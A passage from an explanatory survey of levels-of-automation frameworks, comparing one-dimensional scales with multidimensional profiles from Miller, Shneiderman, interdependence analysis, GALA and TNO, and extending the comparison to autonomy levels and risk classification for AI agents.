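Resources need an authority setting too. The computer might be free to use a drone from the operator's own company of soldiers but need permission to use the battalion's. A full description therefore has four entries: the task, the authority over the task, the resources, and the authority over the resources.

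Abstraction puts two tasks in order only when one contains the other. The overflight contains the flight to the target, which contains each flight to a waypoint. But getting airborne and taking photographs are separate parts of the mission, so neither is broader. Counting the layers above each task would give it a number, but that number depends on how finely the analyst divides the mission. Aggregation has the same problem. Two drones are more than one of them alone, but whether two small drones are more than one large one depends on what the analyst counts. Only resources with a common unit, such as money, are easy to rank.

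### Whether "recommend" ranks above "monitor"

Miller divided authority into seven categories:

| Category | What the automation may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without reporting |
| Inform | Plan and act, and report |
| Override | Plan and act unless the supervisor steps in |
| Approval | Plan, and act once the supervisor approves |
| Recommend | Propose a plan; the supervisor decides what to do and who does it |
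| Monitor | Watch the supervisor plan and act, and offer criticism or improvements |
| None | Nothing |

The five categories from "full" down to "recommend" are in order because the human gains a report, then a chance to step in, then the right to approve, and finally a choice of who does the work. "Recommend" and "monitor" differ instead in the job the computer does.

Suppose an airliner has to divert. A program with "recommend" authority names an airport before the pilots have chosen one. A program with "monitor" authority waits until they choose, and warns them if the runway is too short. If we score proposing a plan and checking the human's plan as separate dimensions, "recommend" is (1, 0) and "monitor" is (0, 1), so neither ranks above the other. "Recommend" would rank above "monitor" if a program that may recommend also had to check what the pilots then did, but Miller's definition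 of "recommend" doesn't require this.

The "monitor" category is still useful because it covers aids, such as Layton and colleagues' sketching tool, that don't fit any level of the Sheridan–Verplank scale.

Using several measures gives an experimenter more conditions to test. Three breadths of task and the six categories above "none" make 18 combinations, and comparing two sets of resources doubles that to 36.

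In a later article (2018), Miller discussed the risks of dividing a complex range of interactions into discrete levels. He granted that levels can reveal some causal links between features of automation and human performance, but argued that they omit details a designer needs, including the shared understanding that people and machines use to negotiate who does what. His own categories also omit details. "Override", for example, covers veto windows of any length. Adding dimensions doesn't solve this if each dimension still has only a few steps.

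### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected that a one-dimensional list makes designers think they must give up human control to gain automation. He proposed treating the two as separate dimensions, each of which can be high or low:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Cameras, surgical robots |
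| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

A surgical robot lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. The surgeon decides where to cut, and the robot controls the fine movement. Human control and machine control can both be high because an operation involves many decisions, and the surgeon makes some while the robot makes others.

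The trade-off between human control and automation is harder to avoid for a single decision, because a robot can't choose where to cut if the surgeon has already chosen. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table described one decision at a time, so Shneiderman's objection applies mainly to people who give a whole machine one level. Even for one decision, a designer can sometimes add control without removing automation. For example, an undo button on a level 7 system lets the human reverse an action that the computer still selects and starts.

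Shneiderman gives no rule for measuring either dimension, and his examples don't fit an obvious one. A land mine and an airbag both react to a sensor without human approval, yet he places the land mine under low automation and airbag deployment under high automation. The difference can't be in their authority to act. It may be technical complexity, since he describes the land mine's corner as the one for simple devices, but a complex machine can also leave every decision to its user.

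An experiment with two settings on each of two dimensions needs only four conditions. Defining "control" is harder, because a person who can stop a machine at any moment but can't adjust it has more control in one sense, and less in another, than a person who can adjust it only before it starts.

A high score on both dimensions is also not always best. Shneiderman warns against excessive automation, citing the 737 MAX's MCAS software, and against excessive human control. Aircraft have interlocks that deliberately limit pilots' control by preventing them from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

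### Interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who had criticised the ordering of levels, proposed in 2018 that designers drop levels and analyse interdependence, meaning the ways in which people and machines rely on each other. The designer divides the work into subtasks and lists the abilities that each one requires. For every ability, the designer then judges how well one party could do the work and how the other could help. A 2014 version of the method records the answers in four colours:

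| Colour | The party doing the work | The party helping |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it all | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it all, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Can contribute but needs help | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

In a diversion, the computer might be green for calculating fuel and red for noticing that a passenger is ill. The crew would be orange as helpers on the second task, because the computer can't allow for an illness nobody has told it about. The designer can then see that the crew need a way to enter medical needs. The designer also uses the method to work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

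The colours for the party doing the work run in order from most to least capable, but the colours for the helper don't. Efficiency and reliability are different benefits, and red means that help is impossible, not that nobody needs it. This isn't a problem for a designer, who reads each cell separately and never adds them up. But the table doesn't give an experimenter a variable to plot. An experimenter could instead compare two versions of a system that differ in one dependency.

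The analysis takes time because the designer has to make 40 judgements, one for each combination of ten abilities, two parties and two ways of assigning the main role. These judgements describe what the parties could do, so two systems with different levels of automation can have identical tables.

Shneiderman also rejects the one-dimensional list, but disagrees with Johnson and colleagues about what should replace it. They design the machine as a partner in joint work, while he thinks computers should support people rather than be teammates.

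### The defence of levels

The simplicity of levels can outweigh the detail they lose. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied to Kaber's doubts about whether the degree-of-automation model helps designers. He argued that both simplifying and elaborating the model could answer some of those doubts.

A NASA presentation reduces the four stages of information processing to two. When each of the four stages is either automated or not, 46% of the pairs of combinations are incomparable, as with the four cockpit features. With two stages, there are four combinations and only one of the six pairs (17%) is incomparable. The simpler version makes ranking easier by ignoring some differences. For example, it would presumably treat a computer that only gathers data the same as one that only analyses it, because both help people work out what is going on.

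Levels may also be useful for prediction, since a designer choosing between two comparable systems could apply the lumberjack model without knowing how far apart their levels are. According to the same slides, however, transparency can reduce the harm when automation fails. Two systems with the same degree of automation should then perform differently in a failure if one shows more of its workings, so predicting failure performance requires a second dimension.

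Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the model predicts well enough to guide design. A fair test would be to predict the results of new experiments twice, once from a single rank and once from separate dimensions. The single rank might predict better while data are scarce, because four dimensions with two settings each have 15 effects if all interactions are included, and these would be hard to estimate from the few experiments on failure performance.

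Other experts in the 2018 debate doubted that a better formula would help much. In EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan suggests that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be impossible, and that design will still depend on experience and trial and error. John Lee recommends using several perspectives instead of refining the question of who does what.

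Engineers still have to divide the work and explain the division to each other. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, defend levels for this purpose, but they give each of the four stages its own level from 0 to 5. Their example is a tool that helps air traffic controllers sequence arriving aircraft:

| Version | Gathering information | Analysis | Decision | Action |
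|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Possible version for busier traffic | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The busier version dominates the normal one, so the framework can rank these two designs. But six levels at each of four stages make 1,296 profiles, and the framework cannot rank 77% of the possible pairs because each profile is higher than the other at some stage. Some levels also cover more than one kind of help. At decision level 1, for example, the computer may generate alternatives or evaluate the operator's.

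van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, want levels to serve as a shared language for designers, engineers, commanders and policy-makers. The researchers, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, took an eight-level list from NASA and gave each level a name, such as "task delegation" for level 4 and "goal delegation" for level 6. They built interfaces at these two levels for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats, and two naval experts tried them in a scenario with growing time pressure. The experts preferred neither level throughout.

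The researchers then combined the levels in a new version. The computer gathered and interpreted information at level 6, proposed actions at level 4, and carried out routine manoeuvres at level 6, but safety-critical actions followed the level 4 rule. Two more experts evaluated this version, and the researchers concluded that a mixture suited the work better than one level throughout. Four experts are too few to establish a general preference, but the result is consistent with using levels to name the parts of a profile.

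Names don't remove every ambiguity. At TNO's level 4, the human selects a task from the computer's proposals, but the computer carries out its own proposal if the human doesn't answer in time. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe the human as "in the loop" at this level and call the safety-critical version "human-approved", even though the computer can act without the human's explicit approval, as at level 6 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale.

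Levels that help engineers may still confuse users. Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues point out in *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) that a driver experiences modes (the states a car can be in) and the transitions between them. A car built for a higher level may offer more modes. Three modes allow up to six transitions, counting each direction separately, and five allow up to 20. Flemisch and colleagues therefore combine levels with modes and reusable patterns of interaction, and warn against offering every mode that is technically possible.

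Researchers still use levels to frame questions about newer systems. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that decision aids often automate a person's analysis when designers meant to support it, and that this may reduce reflection and learning.

### Levels for AI agents

The same choice between one scale and several has come up for AI agents, programs that use AI models to plan and carry out tasks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a designer means an agent to work without its user. They describe five levels by the user's role:

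| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct the whole task and call on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and the results, or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Mainly the agent | Give feedback and pause the agent, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve important actions and help when the agent is stuck |
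| 5 | Observer | The agent | Watch the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Several steps change more than one thing. Between levels 2 and 3, the agent takes the lead in planning, and the user may lose the power both to take over and to edit the agent's work directly. If people did worse at level 3, an experimenter couldn't tell which change was responsible. Between levels 4 and 5, the agent stops asking for approval and for help. On the four dimensions used earlier, the 2000 wording of the Sheridan–Verplank scale has only one such step, from level 6 to level 7. TNO's list is less tidy, since its last step removes both status updates and the chance to intervene.

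Levels can be in order even when the steps between them combine several changes. Feng and colleagues' levels are in order if autonomy is measured by who leads the work and how much power the user keeps, but not if it is measured by how little the user and the agent communicate, because communication is most frequent at level 2.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A capable agent can be at a low level if it has to consult the user before every action. But the test they propose for measuring autonomy partly measures capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach that rate.

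Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks alone, 85% with approvals, and 95% with advice as well. The agent is at level 5 if the required completion rate is 60%, level 4 if the rate is 80%, and level 3 if the rate is 90%. A weak agent that never asks for help could also end up at a low level, even though its designers gave the user no role. The test takes five rounds to place an agent at level 1. Evaluators can reduce the number of rounds by starting with a guess. For example, they need only two rounds to confirm a correct guess of level 3.

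*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to manage risk and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. This only requires the levels to be in order, but the order of autonomy may differ from the order of risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that needs a single approval to do so. The two agents pose similar risks.

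### Two agents with the same level and different profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the power to affect the environment. Goal complexity is how complicated the agent's goals can be, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. They scored four systems, all from 2024 or earlier:

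| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model able to operate software | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same level of autonomy. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but people start and end its games. Claude carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would supervise both equally, although AlphaGo can affect only a game and Claude can send commands to other software. Claude matches AlphaGo on autonomy and scores higher on every other measure, so it dominates AlphaGo on the full profile.

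The profile doesn't fully rank the four systems, because three of the six pairs are incomparable. ChatGPT-3.5 scores lower than AlphaGo on autonomy but higher on the other three dimensions. The car scores higher than both language models on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. Adding the scores would put the car first with 14 points and Claude second with 13, but doubling the weight of generality would tie them at 16.

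The dimensions also contain the problem they were meant to solve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel calculate efficacy from the size of an agent's effects and the kind of environment it works in. If we number small, intermediate and comprehensive effects 1 to 3, and simulated, human-mediated and physical environments 1 to 3, their table of scores follows the formula

efficacy = effect + environment − 1.

An agent that can only observe scores 0, while an agent with complete control of a simulated world and a robot with small effects on the physical world both score 3. The agent in the simulated world ranks higher on effect and the robot ranks higher on environment, so they are incomparable, but the formula gives them the same score. It weights a step in effect and a step in environment equally, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that different uses may need different weights.

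The autonomy dimension also mixes two measures. It is adapted from the SAE driving levels, and the step from level 2 to level 3 changes both how many tasks the agent does and how closely a human has to watch it. An agent that does most of its tasks alone while a human stands ready to take over at any moment fits neither level well.

Other researchers divide the subject differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey ways of measuring agents on five dimensions, of which autonomy is only one. Another is interaction with the environment, which itself includes navigation, the use of tools and several other abilities. One common measure of navigation combines success with the length of the route:

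score = the average of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where S is 1 if the agent reaches its goal and 0 if not, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route it took. An agent that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. So does an agent that takes the shortest route half the time and never arrives the other half. A delivery company would probably prefer the slow agent, and could tell the two apart only if the experimenter reported success and distance separately.
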